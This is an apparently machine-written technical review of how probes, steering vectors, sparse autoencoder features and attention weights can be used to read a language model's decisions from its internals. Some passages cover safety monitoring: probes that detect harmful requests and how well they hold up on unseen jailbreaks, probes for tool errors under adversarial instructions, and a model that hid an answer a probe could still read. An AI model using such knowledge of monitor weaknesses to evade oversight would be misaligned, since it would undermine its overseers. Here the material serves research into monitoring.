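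From the same hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the next candidate 96.6 per cent of the time and the final answer 22.1 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 18.6 per cent for the final answer. For the next candidate Han and colleagues use a stricter chance level of 23.4 per cent, because a probe could have learned merely to rule out the correct answer. They define the emission gap as

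gap = (accuracy on next mention − chance) − (accuracy on final answer − chance)

which comes to about 0.70 here and 0.575 for Llama-3.1-8B. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was at chance. Four tokens before, it scored 39 per cent, and one token before, 86 per cent. Two tokens afterwards it was back down to 39 per cent. The separation wasn't peculiar to the last layer, either, since it also appeared at layers 20, 24 and 28 of 32.

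A probe could also miss the final answer because the probe is too weak. To test this, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to the hidden states and retrained the probe. It then found the answer 97.5 per cent of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7 per cent at a tenth and 24.9 per cent at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1 per cent without the vector. So the probe can detect even a faint signal of this kind, but it might still miss an answer that the model encodes in some other way.

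The models may also not have made a decision yet. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it had to solve the puzzles without writing any reasoning, so these models probably haven't worked out the answer when they mention an early wrong candidate. The experiment shows that a strong readout of an answer can occur without a decision, but not that this is true of every early readout.

Han and colleagues themselves report a clear counterexample. They let Qwen3-8B reason about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and used a larger probe that reads all the hidden states up to the current position. The probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 points when predicting the next letter mentioned and by 63 points when predicting the final answer. Before the model had referred to any option, the probe already beat that baseline by 40 points on the final answer.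 On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer only 12 per cent, so it was predicting the model's choice rather than solving the questions.

The size of the difference is hard to interpret, because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next letter keeps changing. The two experiments also differ in task, positions, model and probe. To find out which difference mattered, Han and colleagues ran the larger probe on DecisionDepth, but the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably, so their failure isn't evidence about what the hidden states contain. A plausible reading is that final answers are readable early when the model could have answered without reasoning, which also fits the results of Cox and colleagues.

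This objection is weaker for probes applied just before a model starts to reason about a tool call, because the next word is something like "The" whatever the model will decide. Such a probe can't succeed by detecting an upcoming decision word, though it can still succeed by detecting features of the request. The objection is stronger for the score of 0.976 in *Why2Speak*, which comes from the end of the reasoning, immediately before the model writes its choice. It is also stronger for a version of Qwen3-8B that *Why2Speak* fine-tuned to choose without reasoning. That model's decision was readable from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, but the decision was the very next token.

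A probe that appears to read the final answer partway through the reasoning may only be detecting the answer the model is about to mention. Training a probe on the next mention can reveal this. If the final answer is still readable where the next mention is a different answer, the probe has found more than the upcoming mention. This doesn't show when the model settled on the final answer, or whether it uses the information the probe found.

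### Control labels

Shuffling the labels before training breaks the connection between hidden states and decisions, so the score a probe still gets is its true baseline, which can be higher than chance. In *Why2Speak*, a probe for the five kinds of gap should score 0.20 by chance, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.29. The real score of 0.506 is well above that baseline, but the 0.335 at the end of the reasoning is only slightly above it.

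Shuffled labels can also reveal a badly designed test. Han and colleagues ran their two-target comparison on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the next option again seemed much easier to read than the final answer. But a probe trained on shuffled labels for the next option was right 43 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 33 per cent, because models tend to discuss options in order. Han and colleagues left this result out of their main evidence.

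A *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, tests whether a probe is memorising. It gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. If the probe does almost as well on this task as on the real one, its score reflects its own capacity more than the hidden states. The risk grows with the size of the probe. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a large probe can memorise quirks of a dataset and learn a mapping that the model doesn't implement. Han and colleagues saw this memorisation when they trained four increasingly large probes to read the final answer before any reasoning. Accuracy on the training data rose from 30 to 96 per cent, while accuracy on new data stayed between 16 and 19 per cent, close to chance.

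A probe that passes these checks may still rely only on information already in the text, so it also needs a text-only baseline. For a probe placed inside the reasoning, this baseline should include the words the model has written so far. The text classifier in *Why2Speak* reads only the conversation, so its score of 0.631 is a fair comparison for a probe placed before the reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, however, the model may have nearly stated its choice, and a classifier that read those words might do as well as the probe.

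### Changing the hidden state

None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), the model was instructed to withhold an answer. A linear probe recovered the answer every time, from the same token at which the model refused. The model never gave the answer, so using the probe to predict what it would say would have failed in every case.

Adding a direction to the hidden states, as in the "Baby Shark" experiment, can show whether it affects the decision. Researchers call this *steering*:

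h′ = h + αv

Here v is the difference between the average hidden states for the two decisions, and α sets the strength. Esakkiraja and colleagues used positive values of α to induce tool calls and negative values to suppress them, on 100 held-out requests for each combination of direction, model and benchmark. They reported that 7 to 79 per cent of decisions flipped. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the share ranged from 11 per cent for suppressing GLM-Z1-9B's tool calls on one benchmark to 79 per cent for inducing them on the other.

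In one case, subtracting the vector suppressed a tool call for a user who wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The probe had predicted the call with a probability of 0.9992, and Qwen3-4B normally searched for a salon after a few sentences of reasoning. After the subtraction, the model wrote nearly three times as much, mostly about whether the city needed a state after it, and then asked the user for more details.

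Any large enough change to the hidden states might disrupt a decision, so steering experiments need a control too. Esakkiraja and colleagues added a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it flipped no decisions. Cox and colleagues used random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe direction. These flipped answers at rates that levelled off around 50 per cent, as one would expect if the model had broken down and was guessing between two options. The probe direction flipped more answers in every pairing of model and task, by the widest margin in the larger models, which random vectors affected less.

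These experiments show that the direction can influence the decision. It is less clear whether it ordinarily does so before the reasoning, because both groups also added the vector while the model was writing its answer. The vector may only have made one answer more likely at the last moment. Cox and colleagues found some responses in which the reasoning was correct but the conclusion contradicted it, as last-minute interference would produce. In others, the reasoning included an invented fact that supported the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player, so the vector must have affected more than the final word. Cox and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by stopping the addition just before the answer, but they haven't yet tried this.

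Han and colleagues also tried steering, and first checked whether it could change an answer at the point where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the rest of the steering experiment. They then replaced the entire layer-20 hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model wrote the other name in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without any replacement. The state before a name clearly affects which name the model writes. The evidence that it doesn't affect the final answer is weaker, because Han and colleagues designed this test after seeing the first one fail and hadn't specified how small an effect they could rule out.

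### Does a good probe show a linear representation?

An accurate linear probe doesn't show that the model represents the property as a direction, though researchers often draw that conclusion. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows why. If a network computes enough different nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property, even if the network's weights are random.

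They describe a stricter standard, on which the property z has to account for most of what varies in the representation f:

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x), with ε small and uncorrelated with z

To test this, they reverse the probe and measure how much of the variation in f they can predict from z. In a simulation with two underlying properties, an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on a random network with about 100 units. At 1,024 units, the ordinary probe was essentially perfect on a random network and two trained ones, but the reverse prediction gave different results for each. It explained about 20 per cent of the variation in the random network, 78 per cent in a network trained to output the properties, and 99 per cent in one trained the same way with a penalty on large weights.

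Kutluozen and colleagues' experiments cover simulations and vision models, not language models. The strict standard would be odd to apply to a single decision, because a yes or no is one number and can hardly explain most of the variation in a vector with thousands of entries that also encodes the rest of the prompt. They allow for this by dividing the reverse score by the highest value the representation permits. For same-input prediction on familiar inputs, the geometry doesn't matter as long as the probe works. It matters more when the inputs change, because a probe that relies on a coincidental combination of features may stop working.

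### When the inputs change

Some probes transfer well. Ashok and May trained probes on all but one of their multiple-choice or sentiment datasets and tested them on the one left out. These probes saved 81 per cent of the computation and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The statistical guarantee behind the confidence threshold does not hold here, because it assumes that validation and test inputs come from the same source. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), a direction that separated refusals from compliance when a tool was merely available also separated them when the model was prompted to use the tool, and vice versa. The AUROC was 0.78 to 1.00 across models, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for directions tested under the same conditions they were derived from.

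Other probes fail on what looks like the same task. *Why2Speak* trained its probes mainly on three-line summaries of conversations, and these probes performed close to chance on complete conversations. New probes trained on complete conversations worked, so the decision was still readable, but with different weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes also perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

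Probes that detect errors, which are not quite decisions, can fail under conditions they weren't trained on. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with adversarial instructions. For Qwen2.5-14B in one such condition, the probe's AUROC was 0.431, slightly worse than chance. The model's uncertainty over the words of its tool call scored 0.758, and the inconsistency of its answers across repeated samples scored 0.730. Measuring that inconsistency requires extra queries but no access to the model's internals.

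Interventions may help find signals that transfer better. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) predicted whether a model's verdict on a program would be right, training on some programming languages and testing on others. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the full hidden state scored 0.668. Probes restricted to a few directions that affect the verdict when swapped between inputs scored 0.70 to 0.75, while probes on random sets of directions scored 0.48 to 0.61. For gpt-oss, no method was significantly ahead.

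## Using sparse autoencoder features

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might show which facts about the prompt a prediction depends on, which the weights of a linear probe don't reveal. If one feature is active on luxury brands and another on high prices, an observer could predict a purchase recommendation from a few such features and know what the prediction depends on. A predictor with so few inputs is also less likely to fit coincidences, so it might need fewer known decisions to train on and stay more accurate when the prompts change.

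### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of strengths, one per feature:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

Each row of the matrix E belongs to one feature, whose strength depends on how closely x lines up with that row. The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state as x̂, the weighted sum of the feature directions plus a constant vector.

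Training adjusts both parts on millions of hidden states to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes active features, so most strengths end up at zero. The directions have a maximum length because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. For Gemma-2-9B, whose hidden states have 3,584 entries, researchers can download SAEs with 16,000 to a million features.

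Training with this loss favours directions that help reconstruct hidden states, usually from general text, whether or not they affect the model's decisions. A direction that matters for one particular decision may therefore not get its own feature.

### Putting a feature into words

A trained feature is a numbered direction with no description of what it responds to. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) use other language models to write the descriptions. They run the model being studied on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then give Llama 3.1 70B 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and it writes a description. One feature was active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its description mentioned words for movement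 or change, often a return or reversal. Describing a million features this way costs about $200.

A feature's description depends on which excerpts the describing model gets. If it gets only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it tends to write a precise description that doesn't fit the weaker ones. If the excerpts cover the whole range of strengths, the description can be too vague to be useful.

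The older way to score a feature's description is *simulation*. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's strength on every token of some text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Paulo and colleagues propose tests that need less compute. In *detection*, the second model predicts only which excerpts contain an active token. In *fuzzing*, it is given excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the active ones. A description that names the right words but misses the context they must appear in can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Two further scores measure how much the description helps a language model predict the excerpts, and how similar the description and excerpts are according to a text-embedding model.

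All these scores are based on when a feature is active, but some features are easier to describe by their effect. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B write words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. In such cases, they change the feature while the model writes and measure whether the resulting text makes the description easier to guess.

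Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read a feature's effect from the weights. The encoder row determines when a feature is active, while the decoder direction determines what it adds to the hidden state, and the two can differ. They apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction to find the words it promotes. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of words, though this share depends on their thresholds. Removing such a feature changed the logit of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of similar size. The same calculation with "yes" and "no" would show which features push a decision directly, but it would miss features that act by changing later attention patterns.

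Even a description with an excellent score can mislead, because it comes from texts on which the feature is active. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts similar to each feature's examples. Of 1,347 features with near-perfect description scores, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer. Poor new texts don't explain this, because human raters couldn't distinguish 79 per cent of the failed texts from real examples, close to the 83 per cent for real examples themselves. One known cause is that a specific feature can displace a general one, so that a "maths" feature stays inactive on algebra because there is a separate "algebra" feature. An observer who relies on a feature for high prices could therefore wrongly conclude that price played no role for a car on which that feature was inactive. Such features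 were a small minority of those tested, but Tian and colleagues had excluded almost four fifths of the features they sampled, mostly rare ones and ones that didn't respond to short excerpts.

### Choosing a few features out of thousands

The simplest method is to rank features by how strongly they activate on the prompt, fᵢ(x). This doesn't require knowing the model's decisions, but it favours features that activate strongly on almost any text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that common types of SAE have features that are active on a large share of tokens and often have no clear meaning.

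Rarity weighting, which borrows the TF-IDF formula from text search, pushes such features down the list:

score = fᵢ(x) · log(N / nᵢ)

Here N is the number of reference prompts and nᵢ is the number on which feature i is active. With 1,000 reference prompts, a feature active on all of them gets a score of zero, while one active on ten has its strength multiplied by 4.6. This weighting can remove features that affect the decision when every prompt follows the same template. Each car in *Pando* has a price, so a feature active on every price gets a score of zero even if its strength determines the decision.

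With known decisions, the observer can compare the two classes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use

score = |average of fᵢ over the yes cases − average of fᵢ over the no cases|

Smith and colleagues keep the 16 or 128 features with the highest scores and train a logistic regression on them, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to exactly zero. They also tried fitting a regression with this kind of penalty on all the features and got similar results. The weights can change a lot depending on how many features are included. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) therefore repeats the fit with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 features and ranks each feature by its median position. Before fitting, it puts all feature strengths on the same scale so that features aren't favored just because their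 values are larger.

Finding features whose activity differs between two classes of decisions requires many known decisions, because with only a few, some features will match by chance. Suppose 1,000 features are active or inactive at random, like coin flips. With only ten known decisions, we should expect about one feature to match the answers perfectly and another to match them perfectly in reverse.

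Gradient weighting works even with a single input:

score = fᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · g)

where g is the gradient of Δ, the yes-minus-no logit difference, with respect to the hidden state. If a feature has a strength of 3 and each extra unit along its direction would raise Δ by 0.2, its score is 0.6, which estimates how much Δ would fall without the feature. The other scores measure what is present in the hidden state or what goes along with the decision. This one also takes into account what the later layers do with the feature, although it is only reliable for small changes.

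### Features against raw hidden states

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for features of Gemma 2 that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The search used 2,000 reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset, where a question is unanswerable if the passage doesn't contain the answer. On new questions from the same dataset, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and a linear probe on the raw hidden state reached about 0.9. The probe's higher accuracy is unsurprising, since it fits thousands of weights and a single feature needs only a scale and an offset.

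Neither method was reliable on other datasets. Several features and the probe did well on equations, where the unanswerable ones contain an undefined variable. On questions about the ages of famous and obscure people, a few features did fairly well, but the probe did badly. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The SAE for an earlier layer contained good features for several of these datasets, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them. Combining features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

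Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on many more tasks. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the options. Choosing on validation data imitates the position of a practitioner who can't see the test data, and it prevents an SAE from winning just because someone tried many of them. With plenty of data, an SAE probe scored best on validation data in 14 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

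SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of four conditions where a small set of meaningful features should help: very few examples, unequal classes, partly wrong labels and changed inputs. With changed inputs, they often did worse than logistic regression on the raw hidden state. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, so it detected the English wording rather than the concept.

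A weak baseline can still make SAEs look good. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that took each feature's maximum over the whole prompt beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6 per cent of the time. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative.

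Smith and colleagues studied a task closer to practical monitoring, detecting harmful requests. They tested on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that were absent from the training data. The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on these new jailbreaks. Single SAE features couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts similar to the training data, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the SAE features' performance would drop less. Partly because of this result, their team moved away from basic research on SAEs.

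Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* argues that most such evaluations may underrate how well SAEs work in practice, because they use clean labels and familiar inputs. Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability tools, but the point is reasonable. Kantamneni and colleagues did test noisy labels and changed inputs, although they mostly created these conditions artificially.

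I think it matters more here that none of these three studies predicts a decision. They predict whether a question is answerable or a request is harmful, which are facts about the text. Smith and colleagues even kept the label "harmful" when a jailbreak worked and the model complied. Suppose the model's refusals depend on a notion of harm that differs slightly from the labellers'. A feature that captures the model's notion would predict the labels less accurately than a probe trained on them, but it might predict refusals better. A commenter on the post suggested testing this.

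### What gets lost on the way

Smith and colleagues measured some of the information that an SAE loses by training one probe on raw hidden states and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. The second probe's AUROC was 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new jailbreaks. Part of the problem was that the SAE had been trained on general text rather than the model's own chat replies. After further training on chats, the AUROC difference on new jailbreaks fell to 0.039, and the gap between SAE probes and the linear probe narrowed by about half.

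A good overall reconstruction doesn't rule out a large loss. In many models a few entries of the hidden state take enormous values on certain tokens, mostly regardless of the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a single direction can then account for up to 99.9 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. If w is the share of this direction and the SAE rebuilds it almost exactly, then

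unexplained share of everything else ≈ overall unexplained share / (1 − w)

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variation but left 33 per cent of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the dominant direction hardly depends on the input, the information that distinguishes a yes from a no is probably in the remaining variation, which the SAEs reconstruct poorly.

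The dominant direction also interferes with attempts to find important features. Suppose its contribution to a hidden state is (10, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with a strength of 10 rebuilds this exactly. Two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with strengths of 6.25 each also rebuild it exactly, because their second entries cancel. TopK training does not favor either solution, so which one the SAE learns depends on its random starting values. If an observer deletes the first feature of the pair to test its importance, (5, −3.75) remains. The second entry should be zero, and the error may disrupt the model badly enough that the deleted feature looks crucial.

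Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's SAE features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. When they retrained the SAE from different starting values, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The problem largely disappeared when they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. It was also mild in Gemma-2-2B, the model used in *Pando*, where 87 per cent of the top 50 recurred. But even after the correction, only 44 to 68 per cent of features across the whole dictionary had a counterpart.

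More training data improves SAEs slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of the features closely matched one in the 500-million-token SAE after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on the least data was already close to the 500-million-token SAE at rebuilding hidden states, and its best single features were about as good at detecting known concepts. Two SAEs can therefore support equally accurate predictions with largely different features. This doesn't matter to an observer who only wants the prediction, but one who reads the features as an explanation could get a different explanation from the next training run.

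Nobody knows a language model's true features, if it has any, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them explain about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recover only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

The theory behind SAEs also explains why probes on raw hidden states could fail. Models seem to encode more concepts than a hidden state has entries, which is possible because only a few concepts are active at once. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) that a hidden state can then encode a concept as a direction even when no weighted sum of its entries can read that concept.

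Their smallest example has three concepts in a hidden state with two entries, and at most two concepts are active at a time. With directions chosen for easy arithmetic, the hidden state is

y = z₁(1, 0) + z₂(0, 1) + z₃(−1, −1)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the strengths of the concepts and can't be negative. The answer is yes whenever concept 1 is active. The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. If every active concept has a strength of 1, the two training cases are the points (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The straight line halfway between them gives the probe

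score = 2y₁ + y₂ − 0.5

with a positive score meaning yes.

| Active concepts | Hidden state | True answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | (1, 1) | yes | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 (training) | (−1, 0) | no | −2.5 |
| 1 and 3 (new) | (0, −1) | yes | −1.5 |

The probe classifies every training example correctly but gets the new combination wrong. Adding that combination to the training data would fix this case, but no linear probe can be right for all strengths. With z = (1, 2, 0) the hidden state is (1, 2), and with z = (1, 0, 2) it is (−1, −2). The correct answer is yes for both. Their midpoint is (0, 0), where no concept is active and the correct answer is no. A weighted sum that is positive at both points must also be positive at their midpoint.

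Someone who knows the three directions can still identify the active concepts every time by trying each pair. For example, only concepts 1 and 3 can produce (0, −1), because any other pair would need a negative strength. An SAE is supposed to identify the concepts with a fixed encoder, which is faster but can overfit to the combinations in its training data. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for the best strengths on each input, but this didn't close the gap when they kept the SAE's directions. With the true directions, the search recovered new combinations almost perfectly, so the main problem is that SAEs learn the wrong directions.

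It is hard to say how often this defeats probes on real models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering all of a million concepts, with a hundred active at once, requires a hidden state with about 920 entries for a nonlinear method and about 20,000 for a linear one. A typical hidden state has 4,096. These estimates leave out constant factors, and an observer usually wants to recover one decision rather than a million concepts. The model also computes Δ as a weighted sum at the last layer, so the decision has to be linearly readable by then. The failure is more plausible in earlier layers, where the decision may still depend on a combination of concepts.

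### Finding what nobody thought to label

A probe can only detect a property that someone has already labelled, whereas SAE features are learned without labels. *Position* (2025) argues that this makes SAE features better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones.

The best-known method comes from Movva and colleagues (2025), and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes it. An SAE turns each text into a list of feature strengths, a sparse regression selects the features that best predict an outcome, and a language model compares texts with and without each selected feature and writes the difference as a hypothesis. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the method showed that news headlines mentioning surprise or shock got more engagement, and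 that restaurant reviews mentioning food safety had lower ratings. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies similar methods to language model outputs. One of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for additional context more often than GPT-5 does, with a measured difference of 45.6 points.

With Movva and colleagues' method, an observer could use a model's yes-or-no decisions as the outcome and get candidate rules in plain English. But their SAE takes text embeddings as input, and these can come from any embedding model. The method works without access to the internals of the model making the decisions, so it isn't evidence of an internal signal on its own.

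Kantamneni and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of such a benefit that I know of, using CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label on 25 per cent of them. On held-out sentences where the vote and the label differed, the single feature matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 features did, and that probe matched it considerably more often than logistic regression on the raw hidden states.

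The three classifiers were about equally accurate across all the held-out sentences, so the single feature presumably did worse on the correctly labelled ones. It probably did better on the mislabelled ones because one feature can't adapt to wrong labels the way thousands of weights can. Discovering the wrong labels didn't require an SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression flagged many of the same sentences.

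Features can also show which cue a classifier relies on. In a dataset for telling human from ChatGPT text, one of the most predictive features was active mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Smith and colleagues similarly found a feature for question marks and realised that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before training any probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

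A plain probe can also provide much of this information. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation, so they could have found the same flaw this way. Features are more convenient because public databases already contain descriptions of them. They can also separate several cues that a probe merges into one direction. But the descriptions can be wrong. The best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, yet its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

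Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in reply to Smith and colleagues that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and exclude those that shouldn't matter. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar, using a language model as the judge. For each of three tasks on which SAE probes transferred badly, the model ranked the eight most predictive features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third task seemed to require all eight. Even the larger gain was much smaller than what the probes had lost when the inputs changed.

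## Using attention weights

Attention weights look easier to interpret than hidden states or SAE features because each weight refers to a particular token, and the model already computes them. But a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. A head at the last token could take 70 per cent of its input from the price even if the price didn't decide the purchase recommendation. Weights are more useful when a trained predictor learns which heads to rely on, although most such predictors have been trained to predict something other than the model's decision.

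### A large weight with a small effect

The output of a head at position t is a weighted sum of value vectors:

output = Σᵢ aₜᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value vector of token i, converted to the format of the hidden state, and the weight aₜᵢ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ). Suppose these vectors have only two entries, and a head at the end of a car prompt reads three tokens, one of them a marker for the start of the text:

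| Token | q · k | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1.95 | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| Price | 0.69 | 0.20 | (−3, 0) | (−0.6, 0) | 0.60 |
| Condition | 0 | 0.10 | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 |

The output vector is (−0.43, 0.2). The start marker gets most of the attention but contributes least to the output. It still shrinks the output indirectly, because the weights must add up to 1. If the head couldn't attend to the marker, the other two weights would rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and the output vector would be nearly four times as long.

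A contribution's length doesn't determine its importance either. Suppose the later layers raise Δ in proportion to the second entry and ignore the first. Then only the condition's value vector contributes to Δ, although the condition has the smallest weight. The price affects Δ through this head only by taking attention away from the condition. The weights also don't show why the head attended to the price. The head might respond to any number, or only to high prices.

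Such cancellation between weights and values occurs in real models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured the length of each weighted value vector in BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once. BERT's heads put large weights on the token that separates two passages, but this token contributed little. Its value vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so weights are less misleading there. Common words also had shorter value vectors than rare ones, a difference the weights didn't show.

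### Is attention an explanation?

In the late 2010s, many text classifiers had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word. Researchers often highlighted the words with the highest attention weights as the reason for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

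In most of Jain and Wallace's classifiers, attention weights agreed poorly with gradients, and very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace then searched, separately for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the classifier gave the review the same score of 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Hospital notes from patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights for these notes often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words were strong evidence of the disease.

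Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had inserted these alternative weights by hand rather than getting them from a trained model. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens, so there are many ways to adjust the weights without changing the output. Some of the tasks also didn't need attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word the same weight, the F1 score for distinguishing world news from business news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Success with shuffled weights on such a task is weak evidence about tasks where attention matters.

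They also trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions with different weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the new weights were equally informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them in a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. These are its F1 scores on two of the tasks:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
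|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original classifier | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights contained information about which words matter that the alternatives mostly lacked, although the two did equally well on a task about types of anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what the explanation is for. Attention might give a plausible reason for a prediction without being the only faithful account of how the model reached it. Their training method may work only on some tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, a follow-up from 2022, reports that the method failed to produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows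 from another.

### What still holds for current models

Today's language models are decoders, which read from left to right and have many layers, each with several attention heads. The warning against treating highlighted words as causes still applies to them, perhaps more strongly. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the problem, because it mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state before the attention step. In a simpler classifier without this mixing, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. In a decoder, every layer after the first attends to hidden states that earlier layers have already mixed.

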